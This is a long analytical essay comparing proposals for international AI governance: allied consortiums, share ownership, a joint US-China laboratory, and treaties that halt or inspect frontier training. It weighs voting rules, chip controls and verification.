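If all eight allies agree, the proposal gets 67% of the votes and just passes. If three object, the total falls to 61.4%, and Washington must find another 5.3 points among the remaining shareholders. If four object, only five of the nine founders support the proposal and it fails, even if every other shareholder backs it. Four allies with 7.5% of the votes could therefore stop the most powerful member from deploying a model.

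This protection depends on the founders' separate consent, which the draft treaty leaves out. Under the draft, the United States could deploy the model against the wishes of all eight allies if other states with 14.7% of the votes supported it.

Shares that companies buy create another problem, because companies get no votes. If they bought the whole 23%, and the treaty counted only the remaining votes, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, enough to reach the two-thirds threshold alone. MacAskill presumably did not intend this, since he says the United States would have 52% of the votes. Drafters could easily correct both faults, but allies would need to notice them before signing.

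### The offer to states outside

A state could benefit without joining. Under the draft treaty, a non-member is "in good standing" if it has verifiably not tried to train models above the limit without permission and has not attacked members, for example with cyberattacks. Such a state would get cheap access to some of the project's models, could trade in AI products and would receive part of the reserved 10% of equity. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. States that continued to train frontier models would get none of this. Members would also cut them out of AI-related trade, and the effects could reach well beyond AI.

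Joining is voluntary under this plan. A state that stays out can keep some trade if it gives up building frontier AI independently, but it would be punished for building it. Even states that follow the rules would lose something by staying out, because the draft lists the ability to buy frontier chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or better, as a benefit of membership. A country that buys such chips today would be worse off in that respect than if the organisation did not exist.

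The draft contains no procedure for leaving, but members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A state that disliked the terms could wait for those talks, though the balance of power might be very different by then.

### Why the United States might agree

MacAskill lists "carrots" and "sticks" that might persuade the United States to share control. The carrots include help with costs, secure supplies of advanced chips, and access to foreign researchers who might not want to work for American dominance. American researchers might also be more willing to join an international project than a national one, and to put up with its strict security. Some Americans might value shared control because it would reduce the risk of one person or group gaining excessive power.

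Allies' help with costs gives the United States more reason to join a consortium if those costs are enormous. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The growth rates in Abecassis and colleagues' memo imply much less, about $38 billion for a leading run in 2030 and $74 billion for the computing cluster behind it. The United States could afford the lower figures without allies, so sharing costs may be a weaker incentive than it seems.

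Other countries could pressure the United States with threats. They could refuse to sell it chips or chipmaking machines, or offer these to China instead. They could close their markets to American AI or forbid their citizens to work on it. They could also start a rival project, much as France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom created Airbus to compete with Boeing. At the extreme, some countries could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war.

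MacAskill accepts that many of these threats look unlikely today. He thinks governments would behave differently if they believed that AGI was close and that another country's AGI could leave them powerless. An American government that shared this belief would also offer more for allied help. But he thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. The project would then depend more on sharing costs, and he thinks it would be less likely to happen.

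The founders' strongest threat would also need the cooperation of Taiwan's government, which they would have kept out of the founding group. The Netherlands has leverage because nobody can make advanced chips without ASML's machines, but the factories that make those chips belong mainly to TSMC, a Taiwanese company.

MacAskill calls his note "work-in-progress" from research he does not plan to continue, and he expects many of the details to be wrong. He worries that a consortium could make decisions slowly and concentrate power in a way that well-regulated private companies might avoid. He has also become more hesitant since first writing the note, because he now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up AI research less dramatically, and that companies will make AI follow human intentions for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would weaken the case for such an unusual organisation. He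 still thinks a detailed plan is worth having in case political opinion suddenly changes.

### An alliance without voting shares

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks the United States is unlikely to accept any joint voting. He proposes a partnership between the American government, its democratic allies and leading Western companies. His closest model is the programme that developed the F-35 fighter aircraft. The United States led that programme, and allies paid part of the cost and received technology, contracts and aircraft according to their contributions.

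The United States would inform and consult its partners, then decide. The computing clusters would be on American soil, protected by American security agencies. Taiwan could take part from the beginning. Belfield would still allow private companies to train frontier models, but the partnership could get priority access to the best chips, and eventually a temporary exclusive right to buy them. Companies outside the partnership would then find it very hard to compete.

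The allies' main protection would be their freedom to leave. They would negotiate terms before joining and could withdraw their support if Washington ignored them. This makes membership more clearly voluntary than in MacAskill's plan, but the threat of leaving could weaken over time. Forethought notes that the United States might depend less on its allies once it had enough chips to develop AGI. By then, much of the allies' money would be tied up in American data centres. Belfield would partly reduce this problem by starting with a pilot project and asking partners to commit to one new cluster at a time, roughly every one or two years.

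Belfield compares this partnership with a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. He ranks it first on five, including legitimacy and safety, but second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement. He admits that the F-35 is a slightly uncomfortable model, because the programme became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

If the United States insisted on working alone, its allies might build a joint project without it. They could combine Dutch and East Asian chip industries with British and Canadian researchers, and use cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Withholding these resources from the United States could slow the American project. The bridge-power partnership would use some of the same strengths, but its plan assumes friendly trade in chips, whereas the allies' project would withhold chips to put pressure on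 Washington.

Belfield calls this fallback "second-best". It may be most useful as a bargaining threat to persuade the United States to include its allies properly. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence against China, and he doubts that they could defend themselves or that Britain and France could protect them instead. Their governments would be taking a great risk by withholding chips from the United States.

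### Buying shares in AI companies

A shared project does not need a new organisation of states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that companies build AGI while governments, investment funds and private citizens around the world buy their shares. He considers this close to the present situation, since anyone with access to the stock market can already invest in companies such as Alphabet and Meta. He would widen ownership and strengthen legal protection for foreign investors. The host government, probably the United States, would still regulate the companies.

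A country's share of the consortium's profits could differ from its share of the votes. In one version, a single company called "AGI Corp" issues three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone may buy the first class, while the other two might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. If 90% of the shares were in the first class, 9% in the second and 1% in the third, a country that owned 20% of the company entirely through first-class shares would receive 20% of the profits but have only 1.7% of the votes.

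This is the most voluntary of the three plans. Governments need not sign a treaty or provide public money, and a dissatisfied investor can sell. The plan could also begin immediately, while a treaty might take years. The single-company version is harsher on competitors, because cooperating governments might restrict competitors' access to chips to keep the chosen company ahead. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several would be better.

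He argues that open investment would spread ownership more widely than an American government project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's people. That is an easy standard to meet, and ownership could still be concentrated, because the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth and could buy far more shares than anyone else. Other governments might also prefer an Intelsat-style body to an American company because the United States could tax the company's profits before foreign shareholders received anything.

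Bostrom's strongest argument is that shares would protect foreign partners better than a government's promises. During the Second World War, the United States and Britain agreed in writing to continue cooperating on atomic energy after the war. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from the technology it had helped to develop. Congress can also override a ratified treaty with a later law, leaving the other country without a remedy in American courts. By contrast, the Constitution requires the government to pay compensation if it takes private property, including shares owned by foreigners.

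That protection is valuable but incomplete. As Bostrom acknowledges, American law allows the government to freeze or seize foreign assets in some national security crises, although courts can often review such actions. Even an investor who is awarded compensation may still have no access to AGI. Britain, which developed its own nuclear weapons at great expense, would hardly have accepted money in place of them.

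### Would a minority share reassure China?

A minority share could be a reasonable bargain for a close American ally. The ally would gain income and perhaps some influence, and it already relies on the United States for protection. China, however, fears what the majority shareholder might do with the technology.

MacAskill's rules would give China little power. If every country were in good standing, China's share of the reserved equity would be about 0.9%, based on its 17% of the world's population. That is slightly more than the 0.5% of votes available to the Soviet Union in Intelsat. If China then bought all the shares on sale, which make up 23% of the total, it would have about 24%. It would still need the support of states with more than 9% of the votes to block a major decision. It would have no say in the founders' separate vote, no kill switch and no part of the decryption key.

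China could not be sure of buying those shares either. Under the draft treaty, shareholders could vote to exclude a willing applicant, and a similar vote would decide whether a non-member was in good standing. Neither vote could pass without the United States, because everyone else holds only 48%. A Chinese government that gave up its own frontier models would therefore depend heavily on American goodwill for the benefits it received in exchange, and it could lose access to the consortium's AI if relations deteriorated.

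Bostrom's plan would let Chinese investors profit from American success, giving wealthy and influential people in China a reason to want it to continue. This might make a race somewhat less urgent. But Bostrom says investment rights are not currently enough to make rivals abandon their own AI projects. Even a rival that trusted the United States to respect its shares could fear US restrictions on exports of the most capable AI. He thinks rivals might stay out of a race if it looked extremely likely to end in disaster for everyone, or if one company's lead made competition pointless.

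Belfield would exclude China because of the risk of espionage and theft. He expects China to criticise the partnership and perhaps feel threatened by it, but thinks an allied project would frighten China less than a purely American one, because an American president would find it harder to plan a surprise attack in secret if allies and companies had to cooperate. This reasoning is probably right when the partners can see what the project is doing, but it is less convincing if China regards them as members of a hostile alliance, since several of them are formally allied with the United States.

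Some physical control over the data centres would offer China more than dividends. Bostrom describes a system in which several countries hold cryptographic keys and regularly send signed messages to American data centres. The machines keep running only while enough messages arrive, so a large enough group of countries could stop them by withholding their messages. China could hold one of these keys, but it could not stop the machines alone unless the rules gave it a veto. The United States would be reluctant to give its main rival a veto if it would not let even its closest allies hold kill switches.

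Inspection would require less of both sides than shared ownership. Belfield suggests the partnership could share redacted risk assessments and test results with adversaries, and perhaps admit inspectors. China could then check some of what the project was doing without owning any of it, but would probably still want to keep its own frontier programme in case the inspectors found something alarming.

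## The case for a joint laboratory of the United States and China

The partnerships and consortiums described so far leave China out or offer it too small a share to control anything. China would therefore have good reason to keep its own frontier programme, the one the United States fears most. A body could avoid this by making the United States and China, the two strongest rivals, equal partners in a single laboratory.

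In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib propose that the United States and China share an AI laboratory. They appeal to self-interest more than goodwill. They think each country would be safer sharing the world's best laboratory than running a race it might lose.

### Why rivals might share

Goldstein and Salib begin with the danger of losing the race to build advanced AI. They suppose that such AI could give its owner unassailable military dominance, so the loser might be destroyed in a later war. A country that was falling behind might also attack during the race, while it still had a chance. Some commentators think such an attack could disable the leader's AI without starting a full-scale war, but others dispute this.

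*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), an essay by the same authors from the previous month, compares the contest to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent starts at the beginning, might reasonably run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race.

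The strength of this argument depends on how bad losing is compared with how good winning is. Let W be the value of winning, L the cost of losing and p a country's chance of winning, and let a cancelled race be worth zero. Racing is then worth pW − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(W + L). If losing is nine times as bad as winning is good, a country should prefer a truce unless its chance of winning is above 90%. If W and L are equal, the threshold falls to 50%, and whichever country is ahead will want to race.

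In April 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the American lead over China in AI at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald. By Goldstein and Salib's reasoning, such a small lead should make a truce attractive. But in May, The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that Bessent doubted the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were leading.

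Goldstein and Salib accept that an AI race may have momentum, meaning each step ahead is worth more than the last. This could happen if AI began to speed up AI research. They argue that evenly matched competitors still gain little from racing, because each can match the other's early investment. But if a small lead can grow into a large one, a government has a strong reason to hurry before that growth begins.

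They reject disarmament because countries would lose too much. Building fewer missiles frees money for schools and hospitals, but giving up frontier AI also means giving up the new medicines and economic growth that the same models might bring. This is a good objection to a ban on all advanced AI, but a weaker one to narrower limits. For example, Scher and colleagues' draft treaty aims to halt work towards superintelligence, and countries could keep many of the benefits of less capable systems.

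A model is also much easier to share than a missile, because it is computer code. The country in the lead could give its rival a copy and still have its own. If both countries always shared their best models, neither could gain a decisive advantage by having a better one. But neither could trust a simple promise to share, since the other might hand over an inferior model and keep its best one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore want both countries to get their models from a jointly run laboratory. As long as that laboratory remained the best in the world, each country would know that the other had nothing better.

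### How the laboratory would work

The laboratory would begin as a merger of a leading American company and a leading Chinese one. Goldstein and Salib's example is OpenAI and DeepSeek merging into "OpenSeek". An American and a Chinese chief executive could run it together, with the two countries sharing control and profits equally, the profits through taxes. Both governments would direct their AI investment to the laboratory so it could offer the highest salaries and build the world's largest stock of computing power.

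The laboratory would train one base model and then adjust it into two versions, each suited to one country's politics and values. The two countries would also split inference compute, the computing power used to run finished models, roughly equally. Otherwise, a shared model would be of little use to the country with less compute. If that country had 10,000 times less than its rival, it could run only one copy of the model for every 10,000 its rival ran.

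Goldstein and Salib expect this laboratory to be more careful than two competitors, each of which would fear that safety work might make it lose the race. But the laboratory would still have to stay ahead of every company left out of the merger. It could slow down without being overtaken only if it had a large lead or if both governments also restrained the other companies.

They do not say how a country would leave. If half the chips were on its territory, it could leave with a copy of the latest model and the means to run it, and its former partner would have the same. Both countries would then resume racing from roughly equal positions. That makes membership less risky than in MacAskill's consortium, where the United States would hold most of the votes, although the new race would start with far more capable models.

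### Could either country cheat?

Goldstein and Salib argue that secret racing would be difficult because the most powerful systems will probably need industrial facilities too large to hide. A company that can build a good model with few chips could build a much better one with many. Each government would therefore need to watch only the largest projects. They cite New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia limited their nuclear forces and inspected each other's, as evidence that rivals can arrange this kind of transparency.

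New START's verification broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the United States and China should work harder to reduce other tensions, including those over Taiwan. The advice is sensible, but it implies that an unrelated crisis could end the inspections the laboratory depends on.

Their answer works best against a secret project that starts from nothing. A government in the joint laboratory would already have the laboratory's latest model and could train it further in secret, perhaps with far fewer chips than a new model would need. OpenAI has claimed, without publishing evidence, that DeepSeek made one of its models partly by copying the abilities of an OpenAI model. If that is true, a developer can save a lot of work by building on someone else's model. Inspectors might find every large data centre and still be unable to tell whether one was improving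 the shared model, so the plan would need verification methods that do more than locate data centres.

The joint laboratory's quality might discourage cheating. A secret project would have to keep ahead of a laboratory with the world's best researchers, and a government that kept its best people at home would arouse suspicion. A government caught running a secret project could also lose access to the shared work. This could deter a government seeking a modest advantage, but probably not one that expected a few months' lead to be decisive.

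### Who would enforce the compute split?

Goldstein and Salib do not say who would enforce the equal division of compute. The simplest arrangement would put half of the laboratory's chips in each country, where each government could protect its own half. Neither government would depend on the other to keep its chips running, but this arrangement would not affect chips outside the laboratory.

The October 2025 figures in Abecassis and colleagues' memo suggest how much those chips matter. If each country used all its computing power to run the same model, the United States could run about 4.7 copies for each Chinese copy. To make the two equal, the United States would have to transfer 39% of its computing power to China.

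Washington is very unlikely to agree to hand over existing chips on that scale. It might be more willing to send China a larger share of new chips until China caught up, but even that would mean reversing its export controls. The Commerce Department tightened these on 16 November 2026 by limiting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. Dividing only the laboratory's own chips would be easier to accept, but the United States could still run many more copies of the same model than China could.

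### Would it strengthen the other side's army?

Goldstein and Salib accept that shared research would strengthen both countries' armed forces. They want the two countries to get powerful AI at about the same time, which they think would preserve the current balance of power.

Keeping military uses out of the laboratory would be very difficult. Werbach (2025), a professor at the Wharton School, points out in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that many dangerous uses of frontier AI are also useful to soldiers and spies. These include finding unknown software flaws for cyberattacks, persuading people to become informants and disrupting an enemy's AI systems. Werbach thinks neither country is likely to give up its ability to do these things.

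Equal access to AI would change the balance of power, because the American lead is part of that balance. The United States may rely on better technology to offset China's other advantages, such as its closeness to Taiwan. If the two countries shared a base model, each would also know many of the weaknesses in the other's version. That knowledge might discourage attacks, since a method that worked against one version could well work against the other, but it might also tempt a government to attack first.

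For the United States, the bargain makes most sense if AI is likely to give one country overwhelming power. If AI gives only a moderate military advantage, the United States would be giving up a real lead to avoid an unlikely disaster. China may not share Goldstein and Salib's view of the stakes either. Werbach writes that AGI is less central to the thinking of China's leading developers, and that China treats AI as a means to other goals.

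### What would other countries get?

Goldstein and Salib's plan gives other countries no votes, profits or chips. Everyone would benefit from a lower risk of war between the superpowers, but other governments would face two superpowers that shared the best AI. The plan is meant to stop either superpower from dominating the other, but it includes no safeguard against the two jointly dominating other countries.

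Some of those governments would have bargaining power. The laboratory could not build the world's largest stock of computing power without factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, so both governments could ask for access to the models in return. Poorer countries would have less to offer. The laboratory could adopt MacAskill's idea of reserving part of the equity for all states in good standing, or license its models cheaply to poorer countries.

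China would also have to consider its commitments to other countries. According to Asia Times (2026), it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, proposes that the two countries help governments in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America build the expertise to govern AI. Li suggests a host that both sides accept, such as Singapore. This help would give those governments useful skills but no share in the laboratory.

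### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other of accidents. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that their only earlier round of official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed plans for a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, 2026).

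President Xi visited Washington on 24 September. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, in which the two countries would exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits. They also agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

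Bessent, who leads the American side, gave more detail on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences.

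Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" made by AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", so it is unclear whether the agreement covers smaller ones. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that on the day of the meeting, Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia did issue a joint declaration that nobody could win a nuclear war. Governments can break written promises too, but it is very hard to hold a government to an oral promise that only one side has described.

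None of this is joint research, because the two governments have not pooled money, chips, staff or models. A warning after an accident could prevent a dangerous mistake, but neither government would learn from it how strong the other's best model was, which is the uncertainty Goldstein and Salib want to remove. Exchanging testing methods comes closest to their idea, because governments that test models in similar ways could later compare results.

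More collaborative work is going on outside government. Li describes a dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing that has run since 2019 and produced a shared glossary of AI terms. In a separate series of meetings, scientists from both countries agreed on five "red lines" for AI, including autonomous self-replication. Funding from private foundations has helped the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue survive changes of government, but Li finds that such research rarely reaches policymakers.

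Neither president has offered to slow AI development at these summits. Before the September meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", although Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he said both leaders want regulations. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has insisted that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

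Xi sounds more open to common safeguards. In Washington he said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, and he repeated the point in Shenzhen, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But he did not call for a slower pace. In September he described competition between the two economies as a race in which each tries to catch up with the other, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*.

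Unlike a treaty to limit AI, a joint laboratory would not require either government to accept slower progress, so in that respect it fits their positions better. But it would require the United States to share its lead. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep that lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

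## The case for agreed limits before joint research

Both the joint laboratory and MacAskill's consortium could slow down without being overtaken only if they had a large lead over everyone else. Some proposals would instead limit what anyone may build outside the body. Their supporters think states must agree on those limits before starting joint research, because without them a joint laboratory would be just another competitor.

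Governments considered a bargain of this kind for nuclear energy in 1946.

### The Baruch Plan

At the start of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, but its government knew that other countries would eventually build them. Two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, oversaw a report on how to prevent a nuclear arms race. It concluded that inspection alone would fail. The same plants can make fuel for power stations and material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what each government meant to do with a legal plant. If no country could own such a plant, finding one would be enough to show that somebody was cheating.

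The financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations in June. An international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and it would license and inspect the rest. It alone could carry out research on atomic explosives, so the plan combined a joint research body with a ban on rivals. Baruch also wanted to punish violators swiftly and to stop any state from using its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, once the controls were working.

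The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. Moscow refused to give up its veto and objected to foreign ownership and inspection of Soviet industry by an authority in which the United States could count on a friendly majority. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet support the plan was never put into effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

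It is hard to say whether any plan would have satisfied Stalin, who already had a bomb programme. But each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first, and a similar dispute could arise today over American chips and models. Baruch also intended his penalties for states that broke the agreement, so a state that refused to sign risked little. The AI plans that resemble his try to make refusal much riskier.

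### One laboratory and a ban everywhere else

Hausenloy and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI in their plan for a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. They note that governments did not need to engineer biological weapons before controlling them. AI systems might gain dangerous abilities quickly during training, so testing a finished model could come too late. Someone has to watch the training and be able to stop it, which they think is possible only if all the training happens in one place.

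Outside that place, cloud-computing companies would enforce the ban by refusing to run training above the limit. They already track the size of training runs for business purposes. As chips became cheaper and more powerful, more people could train large models without a cloud company, so members would also keep a directory of chips and control their sale. Export controls would apply to members that broke the rules as well as to states that never signed.

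*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a companion paper, adds a middle tier below the level reserved for MAGIC. In this tier, companies could train fairly large models if they first gave a regulator evidence that the models were safe. Smaller projects would be exempt from MAGIC's rules. MAGIC would also maintain an emergency system, with regular drills, for halting a training run or withdrawing a model from use.

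Miotti has little faith in voluntary promises. The safety policies that AI companies began publishing in 2023 let a company set aside its limits if it thought a competitor was creating an unacceptable risk. That exception makes the promise weakest when a race is most intense. The criticism concerns companies, but a government that had promised to be careful would face much the same temptation if its rival seemed about to win.

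MAGIC would start with models about as capable as those already in use, try to make them provably safe, and build stronger ones only if that succeeded. Hausenloy and colleagues expect its first products to be scientific advances, such as new medicines, which it could share with every member at almost no extra cost. That offer is attractive to countries with no prospect of building frontier AI. The United States and China would give up far more by joining, and both could probably develop many of those medicines on their own.

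### A halt first and a laboratory later

MAGIC would begin its own research as soon as the ban took effect. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 would instead halt development everywhere, possibly for decades, and leave joint development until the end. Their possible conditions for lifting the halt include a globally monitored project to develop advanced AI and years of proven success in making AI follow human intentions.

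The treaty sorts training runs by the number of operations they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Forbidden |
| More than 10<sup>23</sup> of further training for a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to attend each run in the middle band and approve it in writing. If EFAI, the new European laboratory, used its planned computing time evenly through the year, it would reach the approval threshold after about 36 minutes and the banned level after two and a half days. Much of its work on new learning methods would probably also need an exemption from the treaty's limits on research.

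To enforce these rules, members would have 120 days to move their AI chips into declared facilities, except for groups of chips no more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Training a model on that many chips would take about a week to reach the approval threshold and two years to reach the ban. Owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing models. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of electricity use would be used to check that nobody was training a forbidden model.

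Limits on chips alone would weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over four years, and a company could then train it legally. The treaty therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue. Officials would interview researchers who had worked in restricted fields and keep track of their jobs.

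The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the treaty, and each could veto its decisions. Baruch had tried to abolish the veto for punishments, but this draft keeps it even for surprise inspections of suspected secret sites. Either government could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. If one did, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services, with sabotage or force as a last resort. The veto makes the treaty easier for both governments to sign, but much of its enforcement would depend on their willingness to threaten each other.

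States outside the council have less say. The draft has no article on how they would join, though only council members would pay for the regular budget. Those outside may only suggest changes to the treaty, and the council can amend it without their consent. A government could therefore sign one set of limits and later be bound by stricter ones. If it then withdrew, it would have to give up its large chip clusters.

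### Could a coalition succeed without everyone?

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that the treaty it drafted could work without universal membership because outsiders could not get enough chips. Besides TSMC's factories and ASML's machines, AI chips depend on designs that come mostly from American companies and on specialized memory made mostly by three companies. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider that could not buy replacements would gradually fall behind.

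Members would have to stop their citizens and companies from helping forbidden research abroad by funding, teaching or hosting it. Researchers who moved to a non-member country to continue such work could face arrest, while the coalition would pay others to take up safer research. To attract states, the coalition would offer access to its computing clusters and technical help for poorer countries. States that stayed out would lose access to new AI chips, and members might also ban imports of their AI services.

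The argument about chips makes a strong case that the coalition could manage without most countries, but it would still need a few, including the United States and China, whose rivalry it is meant to end. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, China is trying to reproduce every part of the chip supply chain, though progress is slow. If China stayed out, the coalition would face a rival that already had many chips and was learning to make more. Taiwan could take part without signing, much as it accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

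Even a coalition that included both superpowers would need some help from other states. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. That would leave some time to recruit other states, but not the decades that the treaty might need.

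The MIRI Technical Governance Team acknowledges that outsiders could harm the coalition. Members would have to pay to monitor them, which might discourage small countries from joining early. Companies outside the coalition could undercut those bound by its rules, which would then lobby to leave. Outsiders could also develop methods that need fewer chips, although the team thinks a state with little computing power would take many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage. Whether denying outsiders chips would provoke retaliation is a separate problem.

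### A slower race to 2040

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published a less restrictive plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It is a recommendation in the form of a story in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The governments slow the discovery of better training methods, and most of the remaining progress comes from additional computing power.

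One reader who defended the plan explained that its authors expect the treaty to collapse eventually and the race to resume. The treaty would still be worthwhile if AI safety research advanced faster than AI itself in the meantime. This aim is more modest than ending the race permanently, and probably more realistic. But if both governments expect a collapse, each has a reason to prepare for it in secret, and those preparations could hasten it.

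Readers also disagreed about how much research to restrict. One critic said the plan requires AI developers to make their ideas public, which could help someone discover a method that needs few chips. The critic wanted to limit publication and permanently station Chinese experts in American laboratories and American experts in Chinese ones. Another reader replied that both governments would then learn of any very efficient method, and either could use it secretly. Goldstein and Salib's laboratory would have the same weakness.

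One of the plan's writers was open to tighter restrictions if governments wanted them, but worried that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The AI Futures Project also describes a "Plan S", which aims to delay superintelligence by more than 25 years. One member of the group said it might be better than Plan A.

### Inspectors instead of a laboratory

A state that would never agree to stop its AI companies might still accept outside checks on them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a "conditional" treaty that would let development continue unless tests showed an unacceptable risk. Public AI safety institutes, which several governments have already set up, would choose a computing threshold and audit any model above it. They would test each model at intervals during training, while other auditors examined the developer's security and management. If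 an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause.

Agreeing on the threshold would be difficult. The proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* set it anywhere from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a 10,000-fold range. The tests are a bigger weakness. The UK's institute has said that current evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe, so a treaty that pauses development only after a worrying result could let a dangerous model through.

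Security rules may also mean that only a country's own institute can examine the inner workings of its companies' models. China and the United States would then have to trust each other's test results. For this reason, *International Agreements on AI Safety* suggests that an international institution might inspect sites, which could reduce suspicion between states.

Such an institution would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more than CERN. An inspectorate doesn't need a giant data centre or a frontier model that a spy could steal. Its members can keep their own AI companies and need to agree only on what inspectors may see. It also addresses the uncertainty behind an arms race more directly than a shared laboratory does, because inspectors can look inside rivals' own facilities and a shared laboratory's staff cannot.

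The IAEA shows that states will accept a lot of inspection. It monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities and has over 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Scher and colleagues. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept its inspections. The United States, Russia, China, France and Britain allow some voluntarily. An AI inspectorate with the same exemption would check dozens of countries that are not in the AI race and leave out the United States and China. Inspections between those two would be more like the ones under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, and could end as abruptly.

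An inspectorate also has less to offer its members than a laboratory does. The Non-Proliferation Treaty balances inspections with a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology, and an AI treaty would need something similar. Belfield proposes combining an AI agency with an agreement not to sell advanced chips to states without certified regulation, which would bring back the penalty for staying out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes shared benefits and trade as the most promising incentives and suggests that joint research would attract fewer states.

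### Is joining still voluntary?

| Plan | What a member accepts | What happens to a state that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | International control of dangerous nuclear work, with no veto over penalties | No set penalty, but the plan fails if a major power stays out |
| MAGIC | No large training runs outside the shared laboratory | It loses access to AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment |
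| MIRI draft | A halt to large training runs, with monitored chips and limits on research | It loses access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and risks sanctions or force if it pursues superintelligence |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Slower progress under an American and Chinese agreement | If the agreement collapses, the race resumes |
| Conditional treaty | Audits of large models, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | No listed penalty, though trade benefits might depend on joining |

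Defenders of the MIRI draft can say that no state has to sign it. Scher and colleagues describe access to chips as a "positive incentive" to join, since members may keep and buy AI chips under supervision. But most countries can already buy at least some AI chips without joining anything, so offering access to members also means threatening to cut off countries that don't sign.

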